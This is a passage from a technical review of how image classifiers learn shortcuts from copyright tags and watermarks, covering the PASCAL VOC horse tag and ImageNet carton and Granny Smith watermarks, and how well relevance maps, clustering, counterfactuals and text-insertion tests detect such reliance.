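Nobody edited these photographs, so the tagged ones might have been easier to classify for reasons other than the tag. For example, the archive they seem to come from may show horses unusually clearly. The network's results are evidence against this, because clearer horses should have helped the network too. They can't rule it out, since a photograph may suit one classifier more than the other, but together with the results from the edited pictures, they are strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier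 relied on the tag.

### Why the network did not use the tag

The neural network in the 2016 comparison did not rely on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought this was partly because a deep network recognises objects well enough not to need the background, even when the background is informative. Through multitask training, the network also learns one set of internal features for all twenty classes, which they argued favours combinations of natural image features over low-level ones such as copyright text.

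The researchers had some evidence that depth matters. On ImageNet validation photographs, GoogLeNet, a deeper network, placed less relevance outside the object than the network they had used on horses. But they acknowledged that GoogLeNet's different kinds of layers might also have contributed. And a network that relies less on ordinary background won't necessarily rely less on a copyright tag.

An alternative explanation is that the two classifiers learned from different photographs. Only the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, which includes horse photographs with the copyright tag. The network learned its basic features from ImageNet, and its developers then fine-tuned it on 11,530 photographs from the 2012 edition. If few or none of the 2012 horse photographs have the tag, learning to detect it would have helped the network classify horses little, if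 at all, regardless of the network's depth.

It is unclear whether the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2012 have the copyright tag, though one person could check all 11,530 photographs in the dataset in less than a working day.

By 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues were giving more weight to the data. They noted that the 2007 training set is small and not very diverse, and that the Fisher vector classifier has separate entries for each part of the picture, which makes it more likely to rely on whichever part best predicts the label. The network, however, had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so fine-tuning only had to regroup what it had learned into the PASCAL VOC classes. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of ImageNet training from the effect of switching to the 2012 photographs.

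The same paper also contains evidence that depth and multitask training don't prevent shortcuts. The researchers had padded each photograph to make it square by repeating the pixels along its border. On aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, and despite its ImageNet training, the network learned from the fine-tuning data to use them as a sign of "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

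Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) come closest to testing the rival explanation in *How Much Can I Trust You?*. They trained VGG16, a sixteen-layer network, on all twenty classes of PASCAL VOC 2007 together. To measure how certain a relevance map is, they repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and made an LRP map each time. They then took the 5th percentile of each pixel's relevances. A pixel that is positive on the resulting map is positive in about 95% of the individual maps.

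The horse tag was still clearly positive. Like the 2016 network, this one was deep and multitask, but its training photographs are known to include tagged horses. The result therefore counts against the 2016 explanation and fits the rival one.

This evidence is not conclusive, however, because Bykov and colleagues show maps for only two horse photographs and did not erase the tag to see whether the prediction changed. The maps also call for caution because Clark and colleagues found that watermarks can stand out even in maps from networks trained without them. The description of the training does not make clear whether the network started from ImageNet weights. If it did, earlier training on ImageNet is not enough to keep a network from using the tag. If it started from random weights, the lack of ImageNet training could explain the difference from 2016 just as well as the 2007 photographs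 could.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, used a different type of network and relevance map. They trained a convolutional network to give high scores to PASCAL VOC horse photographs and low scores to ImageNet photographs. The network outputs a coarse grid of positive numbers, each computed from a limited region of the photograph, and the photograph's score is based on their sum. This grid is the relevance map, so the score doesn't need to be traced backwards.

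In some of the horse photographs, the tag in the lower-left corner scored highest and the rest of the picture scored low. In others, bars and fences scored higher than the horses. The tag's high scores are further evidence that a deep network can learn to use the tag when its training photographs contain it.

The task was narrower than in 2016 because the network had only one class to recognise. It also had to separate photographs from two collections. A tag that is common in PASCAL VOC horse photographs and rare in ImageNet would help the network do that, even if it could recognise horses well.

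The tag may also have been poorly visible in the 2016 network's input. The network's developers scaled the longer side of each photograph to 256 pixels, compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector classifier, so the text was only about half as tall. The network's maps also came from the central 227 × 227 pixels, which cuts off about 6% at each end of the longer side. In an upright photograph, this removes a strip along the bottom, so a tag right at the edge might not have reached the network. Erasing it would then have had no effect, whatever the network had learned. Bykov and colleagues scaled the shorter side to 224 pixels, which makes the text about 30% taller in a photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2.

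The training photographs seem a better explanation than depth or multitask learning, but no single experiment has separated their effects. One could fine-tune one copy of the 2016 network on the 2007 photographs and another on the 2012 photographs, then train two more copies from random weights on the same two sets. Testing all four on uncropped horse photographs, with and without the tag, would show whether the 2007 photographs are enough to make the network rely on the tag and whether ImageNet training prevents that.

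## Whether a highlighted watermark proves that the model relies on it

In the horse case, a relevance map highlighted the tag, and researchers then confirmed its effect by editing photographs. Much of the evidence about other networks consists of maps alone. A map is good evidence that a classifier relies on a watermark only if a classifier that ignores the watermark would produce a different map. Clark and colleagues used the horse tag as their example and tested whether the maps would differ, using the cat and dog photographs described earlier.

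### Networks that use the watermark and networks that don't

They used three versions of the same 9,600 photographs: the 80/20 version, one with the watermark on half of each class, and one with no watermarks. The watermark was a pale logo with some text near the top of the picture. Its strokes covered about 12% of the pixels, at up to 80% opacity. For each version, the researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the photographs and five random starting points. They then tested every network on all three versions, with these average AUROC scores:

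| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row confirms that the 80/20 networks used the watermark. The 50/50 networks scored about the same on every test, so they had learned not to use it. A map that reveals reliance should differ between these two kinds of network.

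To find out, the researchers made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and made attribution maps of both with five methods. Two were versions of LRP, one using the epsilon rule and the other the alpha-beta rule, which separates positive and negative contributions. Deconvolution, like LRP, passes a signal back through the network. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP start from a black picture and add up how the score responds as the picture turns into the real one.

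For each map they computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

relative importance = average importance of a pixel in the watermark / average importance of a pixel in the whole picture

A pixel's importance here is the absolute value of its relevance, so evidence for and against a class counts equally. A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. The table gives the values for watermarked photographs, averaged over cats and dogs.

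| Method | 80/20 networks | 50/50 networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The same pixels scored between 1.0 and 1.2 on the copies without a watermark. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, and the highest values came from networks trained without watermarked images.

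Clark and colleagues summarised this with R², the share of the variation in relative importance that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while the choice of training photographs, 80/20 or 50/50, explained 2% or 3%.

The second figure slightly understates how much the maps reflect training, because it pools photographs with and without the watermark, and the two kinds of network hardly differed on those without. Going by the published means and standard errors, training explains roughly 15% to 20% of the variation on watermarked photographs for the two LRP rules. So the maps do reflect a little of what the network learned. But someone with a single network has nothing to compare its map with, and a value of 2 could come from a network that relies on the watermark or from one trained without it.

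### Why a watermark stands out anyway

The researchers attribute this to salience, meaning that bright areas and sharp edges attract importance whatever the network has learned. They compared the maps with a Laplace filter, which finds edges by subtracting each pixel from its neighbours and uses no classifier. The filter gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.7, the same as both LRP rules gave it in the 50/50 networks. An earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), found that popular attribution methods often did no better than edge detection at marking the informative parts of an image.

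Brightness matters partly because of how the methods calculate importance. Under the epsilon rule, a pixel's contribution to the network's first layer is its value times a weight, so a black pixel, with a value of 0, receives no importance, while a white pixel, with a value of 1, can. To test this effect, Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well. Yet with the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels, even in the 80/20 networks that were using it. Such a map can therefore miss a real shortcut as well as suggest a false one.

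Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark after the reversal, so they probably respond more to its edges. A network's early layers detect edges, and crisp lettering activates them strongly. Binder (2023) reports in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* that strongly activated channels are likely to contribute a lot to the output even when the layers above them are randomized. This would help explain why text can stand out in a network that has learned nothing about it.

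A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, and networks trained on them learned to use the difference in brightness. Their AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes. Darkness was as good a clue as brightness, but all of the five methods except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained.

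### Suppressor variables

A network can also have a good reason to give weight to a watermark that tells it nothing about the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very small example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the target signal and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. The second input contains no information about s, but subtracting it from the first recovers s exactly. The best model therefore gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1. An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical link to the target, but it helps the model by removing the disturbance from another input.

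*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

A translucent watermark can have the same effect. Let x₁ be a pixel where the watermark covers fur and x₂ a pixel where it covers plain background. If the fur contributes 1 and the watermark adds 3 to each pixel, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the score x₁ − x₂ is 1. Splitting the score into each input's contribution gives x₁ a relevance of 4 and x₂ a relevance of −3. The background pixel looks very important, even though the score would still be 1 without the watermark.

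The removal test can also mislead in this example. Erasing the watermark from both pixels leaves the score at 1, but erasing it only from the background raises the score to 4, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the model relies on the watermark.

Whether the −3 is an error depends on what relevance means. It correctly describes the model's arithmetic. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) sets a stricter condition, that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Someone looking for class shortcuts needs the stricter meaning, because a suppressor does not act as one. Clark and colleagues warn that trying to "correct" a network like their 50/50 ones could make it worse.

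Suppression can't be the main reason the watermark stood out in that experiment, though. The maps highlighted it most for networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to subtract one.

### Other tests of maps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also found this problem on a dog breed task, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks to rely on a tag and others not to, and checked the difference by inserting the tag. They then compared each network's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that didn't. The study tested four gradient-based methods, but not LRP.

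People do poorly with such maps too. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes networks trained on pictures with captions, some of which used the caption and some the object. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recounts that when 50 people saw maps from one network of each kind, only 52% could tell which was which. The 2017 paper had determined what each network used by testing it on pictures without captions, rather than from maps.

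A program can do better than people at telling from these maps whether a network relies on a mark. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks to rely on an added mark and 100 to ignore it, then trained a classifier to tell their maps apart. With a small square as the mark, the classifier was right about 80% of the time on maps from networks it hadn't seen. This fits the faint trace of training in Clark and colleagues' maps. The method is less useful in practice because it requires dozens of networks whose reliance is already known, and these experiments used simple images of single shapes.

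There is also evidence that visual salience alone does not explain which watermarks are highlighted. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network trained on images of zebras tagged with a "Z" in a purple square, taxis tagged with a "T" and cucumbers tagged with a "C". The network did not use the "Z" and instead classified anything without a "T" or a "C" as a zebra. The paper reports that neither Integrated Gradients nor Grad-CAM, another common method, highlighted the "Z", although it was easy to see.

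### How far the objection reaches the horse tag

Clark and colleagues argue that the horse study built a persuasive story about what LRP can reveal from the observations that the map highlighted the tag and that the tag was correlated with the class. Their results show that these observations aren't enough to prove that a classifier relies on a tag. But the case for the horse tag also includes tests in which removing or inserting the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's output. Those tests don't use the map, so the tag's salience in it can't explain the change.

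Salience alone also doesn't easily explain the original maps. If the tag's sharp edges were enough to get it highlighted, it should have stood out in the neural network's map as well as in the Fisher vector classifier's. However, the different LRP rules and the network's smaller input weaken this comparison.

The highest value in Clark and colleagues' experiment was about three times the average importance per pixel. At that rate, a tag covering 1% of a photograph would get only about 3% of the total importance, but the horse tag received almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance. A Fisher vector classifier might still exaggerate salient text much more than a convolutional network does, because it works from edges and gives extra weight to rare patches. Clark and colleagues tested only one convolutional design, so their figures can't rule this out.

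To check whether a tag is highlighted because of its salience or because of the learned weights, one could map the "sheep" and "car" scores of a tagged horse photograph as well as the "horse" score. The Fisher vector classifier computes the same list of entries for all twenty classes, and only the weights differ. If the tag dominated all three maps with no consistent sign, salience would be the likely reason. If it counted strongly in favour of "horse" alone, the likely reason would be the learned weights.

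That check depends on signs, which Clark and colleagues discarded when they took absolute values. In the suppressor example, the signed relevances 4 and −3 add up to 1 however strong the watermark is, while the absolute values add up to 7. Summing signed relevance over the whole watermark might therefore have separated the 80/20 networks from the 50/50 ones better. Signs can be informative in practice. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a bold watermark on a portrait counted against the label "not smiling", while the mouth counted for it.

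The 80/20 networks may also have relied less on their watermark than the Fisher vector classifier did on the tag. They could recognise cats and dogs fairly well without it, so a modest difference between their maps and those of the 50/50 networks is less surprising. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a stronger design, which reassigns labels so that the original image content predicts them poorly and the network has to use the watermark.

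The objection is stronger against the evidence on other networks. Bykov and colleagues took the horse tag's high relevance in about 95% of their maps as confirmation that their network used it, and *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the conclusion. But all the maps were of the same photograph, so a tag that stands out because of its edges could also have high relevance in most of them, even if the network didn't use it.

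LRP's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply to Clark and colleagues. Binder, who worked on both horse studies, responded to an older criticism that some maps change too little when a network's weights are randomised. Binder argued that we should expect maps to change only to a certain extent, so this test is a poor way to rank methods. That defends LRP against one test, but it doesn't show that the network relies on a highlighted watermark.

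The same group has often tested what its maps suggested by altering the images or the network. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), they gave every validation image in a digit dataset the suspect colour and recorded how the predictions changed. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a map that highlighted a watermark across pictures of safes. The researchers switched off the network's filters for the watermark and found that the filters helped the prediction but weren't decisive.

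### From a map to a test

A map is still a quick way to find something worth testing. Nobody was looking for a copyright tag in the horse photographs until a map highlighted one. Before running a test, a researcher can apply an edge filter to the same photograph and make a map for a second class. If the edge filter picks out the watermark just as strongly, the map adds little. The second map is useful because some methods barely distinguish between classes. In Sixt (2020), a version of LRP produced similar maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture.

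Adding more attribution methods is less useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, so disagreement is normal. Agreement can also mislead, since all five methods tested by Clark and colleagues highlighted a watermark that was absent from some of the networks' training images.

To settle the question, one has to change the photograph and look at the output. The three explanations for a highlighted watermark predict different results:

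| Explanation | Erase the whole watermark from the class | Add it to photographs of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class shortcut | The class score falls | The class score rises |
| Suppressor | Little change | Little change |
| Salience only | Little change | Little change if the network knows such marks, otherwise unpredictable |

Adebayo and colleagues quantified the insertion test by adding the tag to untagged pictures that the network didn't assign to the suspect class, then measuring the share that switched to that class. They treated a network as relying on the tag if the share was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the share was below 0.1 for every class and every mark they tried. To test the carton class, researchers have added a watermark to the whole ImageNet validation set.

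An insertion test needs a control, because an unfamiliar mark can change a model's output even if the model never learned to associate it with a class. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks scored 0.871 when half the photographs in each class had one, but 0.847 when most of the marked photographs were dogs. The most likely explanation is that the watermark happened to push them towards "cat". Pasting in a different mark of the same size and brightness would help detect this. If another photographer's name produces "horse" predictions just as often, the classifier is responding to text in the corner rather than to one particular tag.

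## Searching all classes for tags and watermarks

Researchers found the horse tag by chance, when they examined the relevance map of a photograph that contained one. ImageNet is too large to rely on chance, and one person would need about eighteen weeks to look through its training photographs. Researchers have instead examined trained models, which also lets them ignore marks that no model uses. They have sorted relevance maps into groups, generated pictures that a model assigns to a chosen class, and added text to photographs while recording every output of a model.

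### Sorting relevance maps into groups

If a classifier recognises some photographs of a class by the object and others by a tag, it should produce two kinds of relevance map. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for such groups within one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for each photograph, for instance with LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, so that they are quick to compare and a shift of a few pixels makes little difference.
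3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, then look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. Inspect some photographs and maps from each group.

Step 3 uses a technique called spectral clustering. In its simplest form, A is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D is a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. One then computes the eigenvalues of

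L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. There is one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. Suppose six maps form two groups of three, and each map is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. If a single link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The large jump after the second one, known as an eigengap, still points to two groups.

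SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse photographs. In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it was on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because its position on the map depends on the photograph's shape. The number of groups therefore doesn't equal the number of shortcuts.

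The researchers already knew about the horse tag, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. The aeroplane class is better evidence that sorting the maps helps. The researchers had looked through the neural network's maps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing that the network used the padding around aeroplane photographs. They found this by following up on the large eigengaps in that class.

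*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes a test of a simpler method, which skips the relevance maps and looks for pictures that cause unusual activity inside the network. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The researchers put a grey 3 × 3 pixel patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures, trained a network, and scored each aeroplane picture by how unusual the network's activity was. The score was barely better than guessing at picking out the patched pictures (an AUROC just above 0.5).

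The same score reached a perfect AUROC of 1 when the researchers put the patch on pictures from all classes and relabelled those pictures "aeroplane". A frog labelled "aeroplane" is unusual in its class even without the patch, while a tagged horse photograph still shows a horse and so differs much less from the rest of its class.

### The first report of the carton watermark

PASCAL VOC has twenty classes, few enough for someone to study the eigenvalues of each. To search ImageNet's thousand, the researchers behind *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* needed a way to rank the classes. Their program divides each class's maps into groups several times, with a different number of groups each time, and measures how far apart the groups are:

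separability = spread between the group averages / spread within the groups

If a single number summarised each map, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13} would score 50 / 4 = 12.5, while {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} would score 4.5 / 4 ≈ 1.1. The program averages the score over all the groupings of a class, and people inspect the classes with the highest averages first.

The researchers applied this to VGG16 and found several features unrelated to the object. Some garbage truck photographs had the same watermark in the bottom-left corner, and some mountain bike photographs had a grey border and a watermark. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the heads of shop mannequins had high relevance.

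The carton class had two marks: Chinese writing across the centre of the picture, and a small mark from the online marketplace Alibaba, in Latin letters, at the bottom right. The Alibaba mark also appeared in many other classes.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* had reported the Chinese carton watermark by December 2020. Li and colleagues presented it as a new discovery in 2022. They added a measurement of its effect on many models.

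The earlier researchers had tested its effect on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned VGG16 on a hundred of the classes, then added each suspect mark to all the validation photographs. The Chinese writing from the cartons lowered accuracy noticeably, but the garbage truck watermark and the Alibaba mark made little difference.

They suggest that cropping removed the Alibaba mark from most photographs during training. They found the garbage truck result surprising because the maps had clearly highlighted that watermark. It is less surprising given that Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a watermark whether or not the network uses it. The network may also use the mark to support a "garbage truck" prediction even if the mark is too weak to produce one on its own.

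### What sorting can miss

The researchers checked 103 ImageNet classes by hand for suspicious features: the 20 with the highest separability scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign that a class had such a feature. In the other two sets, the score was about as good as guessing. Some of the lowest-scoring classes had a suspicious feature, so a low score doesn't rule one out.

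Separability scores can miss a learned shortcut, as happened in an experiment with handwritten digits. The researchers trained ten networks, colouring 20% of the pictures of a different digit for each. Separability was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy fell below 30% when every test picture was coloured, so the network had clearly learned to use the colour. The network trained with coloured 8s also often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its separability score was close to zero.

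The search also produces false alarms, where a class scores high for reasons unrelated to tags. "Laptop" had one of the highest scores because the class contains many nearly identical pictures of the same laptop lid, drawn from the same angle on a white background. This repetition may itself be a kind of shortcut.

SpRAy also compares maps position by position, so it works best when the mark appears in the same place in each picture. A watermark whose position varies produces maps with little in common. The researchers tried comparing relevance in the network's inner layers, where a feature's exact position matters less, and this helped with complex features. For "swimming trunks", the groups were furthest apart at the fourth layer, and one group consisted of photographs of men's upper bodies. But the mountain bike border and watermark stood out most at the pixel level, so a search for tags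 should probably begin there.

### Separating the watermark from the carton

A relevance map adds together everything that contributed to a score. If a network recognises a carton partly by its edges and partly by a watermark across it, both appear on the same map. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues developed a way to split such a map into several (*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, 2022).

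The method works at a middle layer of the network, where each location in the picture has a list of activations, a. LRP gives each activation a relevance, and dividing this by the activation gives a second list, c, which represents how strongly the class score responds to each activation. The method then looks for a new set of perpendicular directions and divides them into blocks. If U_k contains the directions of block k, the relevance of that block is

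R_k = (U_kᵀ a) · (U_kᵀ c)

For example, let a = (3, 1) and c = (1, 2). The two activations have relevances of 3 and 2, which add up to 5. Along the two diagonals, the relevances are 6 and −1, which also add up to 5. Changing the directions redistributes the relevance without changing the total, so the separate maps still add up to the whole score.

The method chooses directions that give each block very high relevance on at least some photographs, while discouraging solutions that concentrate nearly all the relevance in one block. It doesn't require labeled watermarks. With four blocks for VGG16's carton class, one block responded mainly to the Chinese watermark.

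To test how well this block detects the watermark, Chormai and colleagues took 100 random carton photographs from the training set and checked each by eye. The block's relevance separated marked from unmarked photographs with an AUROC of 0.909. The best group from a version of SpRAy, also limited to four groups, reached 0.842. With only 100 photographs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the comparison favours the newer method but is not decisive.

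In the check by eye, 42 of the 100 carton photographs had the watermark, which provides the missing count for that class. The share in the whole class is therefore likely to be between about 32% and 52%, or hundreds of training photographs. Li and colleagues found no such watermark in the 50 carton validation photographs. Even if only 32% of the pictures available to the later searches had the watermark, the chance of finding none in 50 would be less than one in a hundred million. The later searches must have reached different websites, or something else must have kept the watermarked pictures out.

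Chormai and colleagues also ran a small insertion test. They took the validation photographs of cartons and of four classes that VGG16 tends to confuse with cartons (crates, envelopes, packets and safes), and put a Chinese watermark at 50% opacity on a quarter of the non-carton photographs. Accuracy across the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. Only 50 of the 250 photographs were watermarked, so the six-point drop means that about 15 of those 50, or 30%, were newly misclassified.

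That effect is large, but these classes were the most likely to show one. A crate already looks a lot like a carton, so the watermark doesn't have to add much.

### Turning a pepper into an apple

Unlike relevance maps, which start from photographs of the class, counterfactual images can start from a photograph of anything. The method makes a small change to the photograph that changes the classifier's prediction to a different class, and researchers then look at what has changed. If the classifier relies on the shape and colour of an apple to predict "apple", something like an apple should appear.

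Boreiko and colleagues look for the picture x that solves

maximise log p(class | x), with x no further than ε from the original

where p is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class and ε limits the size of the change. The pixel values also have to stay within their normal range. The search takes 75 steps, and the researchers repeat it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

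The researchers used a robust network for the search because an ordinary one can become very confident after tiny changes that mean nothing to a person, leaving the final picture looking just like the original. A robust network is trained to resist such changes, so the search has to add something visible to raise its confidence.

The distance measure also affects which pixels the search changes. Changing one pixel value by 1 gives a distance of 1 under each of the measures the researchers compared. Changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives 10 under ℓ1, about 2.2 under ℓ1.5, and 1 under ℓ2. Because spreading a change over the whole picture doesn't increase the ℓ2 distance, the search with ℓ2 alters the background. Spreading increases the ℓ1 distance so much that the search with ℓ1 changes a few pixels to extreme colours. The researchers chose ℓ1.5 as a compromise, and most of the changes it produced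 were on or near the object.

When the researchers altered images to make the robust network predict Granny Smith apples, text kept appearing. In one example, the network was 95% confident that the original photograph showed a bell pepper. The altered version had marks like lettering on it, and the network was 94% confident that it showed a Granny Smith. This led the researchers to count the watermarks in the class's images, most of which were iStockphoto's. Pasting an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark onto the original pepper photograph was enough to make the network predict a Granny Smith, with 65% confidence.

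The same method revealed shortcuts other than text. Pictures altered towards "white shark" often gained the bars of a diving cage, and fingers appeared in those altered towards "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up for photographs.

### Counting the false apples

To see whether the pepper was typical, Boreiko and colleagues added the imitation watermark to the ImageNet test photographs and measured precision and recall for the Granny Smith class. They tested the robust network, an ordinary ResNet-50, and Noisy Student B7, a much more accurate network also trained on a private collection of 300 million pictures. Precision fell from 90.3% to 53.2% for ResNet-50 and from 90.3% to 68.3% for Noisy Student B7.

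The researchers report only percentages, but these are enough to work out the counts. The recall figures are 70.0, 73.3, 83.3 and 93.3%, and 30 is the only class size up to ImageNet's 50 test photographs per class that can produce all four. This fits the appendix, where the researchers describe setting aside 20,000 of the 50,000 photographs to calibrate the networks' confidence. That would leave an average of 30 per class. The precision figures then give the number of photographs from other classes that each network called a Granny Smith.

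| | Robust network | ResNet-50 | Noisy Student B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples found, out of 30 | 22 → 21 | 28 → 25 | 28 → 28 |
| Other photographs called apples | 14 → 27 | 3 → 22 | 3 → 13 |
| Precision (%) | 61.1 → 43.8 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 90.3 → 68.3 |
| Accuracy over all classes (%) | 57.5 → 50.4 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 86.6 → 84.1 |

The large fall in ResNet-50's precision therefore comes from 19 additional false positives and 3 missed apples. Precision is this sensitive because the class is small. The 19 additional false positives are less than 0.1% of the nearly 30,000 photographs that showed something other than a Granny Smith.

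The false apples also account for fewer than one in 200 of ResNet-50's new errors, since its accuracy fell by 13.7 points, or about 4,100 of the 30,000 photographs. The researchers attribute most of the fall to the lines in the watermark, which resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel".

If the 4,100 new errors were spread evenly over the thousand classes, each class would gain about four, but Granny Smith gained 19. For Noisy Student B7, an even spread would give each class less than one, but Granny Smith gained ten. This supports the explanation that the networks had learned to associate the watermark with apples, especially as the watermark contains nothing that looks like an apple. But new errors from general confusion are never spread evenly, so a better comparison would use another agency's watermark with similar lines.

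The watermark didn't help either ordinary network find more apples, and ResNet-50 found three fewer. In some of those photographs, the mark probably raised the scores of other classes more than the score of "Granny Smith", or covered too much of the fruit.

The researchers suggest that the private collection contains similar watermarked pictures, because Noisy Student B7 also made the error. That may be true, but the network also learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, which alone could have caused the error.

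Counterfactual images have limitations as a search method. They require a robust network, which is much less accurate than an ordinary one (57.5% against 76.0%) and may have learned different shortcuts. The changes may also be too small to turn the photograph into the chosen class, in which case the picture is of little use. Someone also has to look at the results. The researchers noticed the apples while making pictures for that class, and left an automatic search of all the classes to future work.

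### Ten pictures for every class

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes such a search across all thousand ImageNet classes. It also uses a robust ResNet-50, but it examines the different features the network uses for a class separately, rather than altering a photograph towards the class as a whole.

The last layer before the network's outputs has 2,048 neurons. For each class, principal component analysis finds patterns in which these neurons vary together. The program takes the 128 patterns with the greatest variation and, for each one, generates a picture that strongly activates it. It then keeps the ten pictures that give the network the highest confidence in the class. A person marks any of these ten that mainly show something other than the object.

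High confidence is part of the test because it means the feature alone is enough to make the network choose the class. A feature that appears clearly in a picture but leaves the confidence low might contribute to a prediction, but could not cause one by itself.

Reviewing one class took about 45 seconds, and reviewing all thousand took about 13 hours, less than a fiftieth of the time needed to look through the training photographs. The first person marked 337 pictures. A second person checked them, and after the researchers removed those on which the two disagreed, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

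These 322 features include shortcuts of every kind, so they are better evidence about ImageNet's shortcuts in general than about its watermarks. Nearly a quarter of the classes had at least one. The true share is probably higher, because a person saw only ten pictures per class and the researchers discarded every doubtful case. This share applies to one robust network, and other networks may not have learned the same features.

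### Adding text and recording every output

A direct way to search for text shortcuts is to add text to ordinary photographs and see which class scores rise. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues did this with their set of 998 ImageNet photographs, each 224 pixels wide. They copied each photograph and added a random string of seven characters at a random position, in font size 30. They made separate copies for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters, using the twenty most common of each, and for the digits 0 to 9.

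They ran all the photographs through 20 networks trained on ImageNet. For each output, they calculated the AUROC for telling the marked photographs from the originals. A value near 1 means the text consistently raises the output, and a value near 0 means the text consistently lowers it.

Chinese text had by far the strongest effect. It raised the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", among others, so the watermark problem extends well beyond cartons. It also consistently lowered some other outputs. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, and the classes most sensitive to them included some whose images normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

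Bykov and colleagues conclude that the networks' response to Chinese text is a shortcut, because a broom has no natural connection to writing. This is plausible, since brooms, aprons, monitors and safes, like cartons, are goods that a factory or wholesaler might photograph for a catalogue. But Chinese characters also have more strokes in the same space than Latin letters, so they change the picture more. Hindi characters are fairly intricate too and had a much smaller effect, which makes stroke density less likely to explain the whole result. Random patterns with as many strokes as Chinese characters would be a better control. Counting the Chinese watermarks on the broom and apron training photographs would also help, and at two seconds per photograph would take less than an hour and a half for both classes.

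### Why a sensitive output may change nothing

In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese text. This count includes outputs that fall as well as those that rise, and it depends on the AUROC threshold for sensitivity, so it doesn't show that the network has 285 watermark shortcuts.

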